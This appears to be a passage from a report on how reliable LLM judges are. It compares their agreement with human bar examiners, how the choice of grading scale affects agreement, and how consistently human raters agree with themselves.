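| Average of the other 12 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.3 |

The question was whether a company had to pay for refrigerators that its former directors had ordered in its name. The candidates correctly concluded that it did, but did not cite the section of the law that protects a seller who acts in good faith. Under the grading rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 to 8 if it is "good", but the rules don't cover an answer that omits the decisive section. Of the three examiners, only Examiner A treated the omission as fatal.

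Without these three answers, alpha is 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges. Examiners B and C had a weighted kappa of 0.75 with each other on all 15 answers, higher than the judges' average. The sample is very small, and the 95% interval for the difference in alpha between the two panels runs from 0.03 to 0.76. Three of the 15 answers were written by Claude 4.6 Opus, one of the judges.

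The judges' agreement with one another doesn't show that they graded the disputed answers correctly. If the Bar Council ruled that examiner A was right, all three judges' scores would be more than four points too high on average, but their agreement with one another would not change. Agreement is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the judges would make different mistakes. These judges all worked from the same model answer, and when Akarajaradwong and colleagues removed it from the prompt, alpha between the judges fell from 0.77 to 0.47.

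Examiners B and C and the three LLM judges gave another answer similar scores but disagreed about whether the candidate was right. The two examiners decided that the candidate had reasoned well but reached the wrong conclusion, and gave scores of 4 and 3. All three judges thought the conclusion matched the model answer, and gave scores of 4, 4 and 5.5.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models, including the original three, grade the same answers. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near examiner A on the disputed answers, with scores of 5.5, 1 and 0.5. Of the other models, 22 gave those answers average scores of at least 5, close to or higher than those of examiners B and C, and three averaged between 4.5 and 5.

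A developer who picks the judge that agrees best with the panel will therefore pick one that agrees with the majority. Pooling the examiners' scores would also favor the majority, since the medians for the disputed answers are 7, 7 and 6. The Bar Council could resolve the disagreement by adding a sentence to its grading rules. Until it does, a benchmark could report the disputed answers separately.

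Rerunning a judge can't reveal a dispute like this. The researchers ran each of the three main judges three times at temperature 0, and all three largely repeated their scores, with alphas between runs from 0.877 (GPT-5.4 Pro) to 0.998 (Claude).

### The choice of grading scale

Agreement between people and judges can also change with the range of the scoring scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales, all of which allowed fractions. The researchers calculated the intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average judge score, using the form that counts a constant gap between the two as disagreement.

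| Scale | All 150 items | MT-Bench items only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.517 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.570 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.470 |

Overall, agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale. On MT-Bench, which had only 25 items, it was highest on the 0–10 scale and lowest on the 0–100 scale. With 150 items, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval of about 0.80 to 0.89. Comparisons on the same items are more precise than this interval suggests, but the difference of 0.013 between the 0–5 and 0–100 scales could easily be chance.

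Disagreement within each panel doesn't explain why the panels agree less with each other on the scale from 0 to 10. The average of 12 people had a reliability of 0.957 on the scale from 0 to 5 and 0.941 on the scale from 0 to 10. The average of the judges had a reliability of 0.944 on the shorter scale and 0.950 on the longer one. These figures would lower the upper limit on agreement between the panels only from about 0.950 to 0.945. More likely, people and models place similar answers at different points on the longer scale.

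These figures are also averages over two panels, so they overstate how well a single judge would do. On the scale from 0 to 5, GPT-4o's agreement with the average human score was 0.816, and Mistral 7B's was 0.596. Neither figure is directly comparable to a judge's agreement with one person or to a result from another scale.

### How consistently people agree with themselves

If examiner A regraded the disputed essays a month later and again gave them 1, 1 and 2, the disagreement would clearly be about standards. If the new scores were 6 and 7, it would look like noise. Measuring how consistently human raters agree with themselves would distinguish these cases, but few studies of LLM judges do it.

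In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person and GPT-4o each sorted the same news articles by topic twice, without seeing their earlier labels. Alpha between the two rounds was about 0.80 for the person and 0.93 for GPT-4o. Given the limit for two noisy raters, alpha between GPT-4o and that person could be at most about 0.86, even if they had exactly the same idea of each topic. The human figure comes from a single annotator doing a simpler task than grading an essay or an agent's work.

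*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) included five repeated questions in the set that each annotator rated. Five repeats are enough to notice a careless annotator, but a single changed rating lowers the share of exact matches by 20 percentage points.

None of the studies of agent judges described earlier reports how often an annotator gives the same verdict after reading the same trajectory twice. Their human baselines therefore don't separate each annotator's inconsistency from real differences in standards between annotators.

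Li and colleagues have data that could help with ordinary answers. Their 12 human raters scored the same 150 items three times, about a week apart, but on a different scale each time. After rescaling the LLM judges' scores to a common range, the researchers found that the intraclass correlation across the three scales averaged 0.74 on MT-Bench and about 0.95 on ToxiGen, a set of statements rated for toxicity. They did not publish the same calculation for the human raters.
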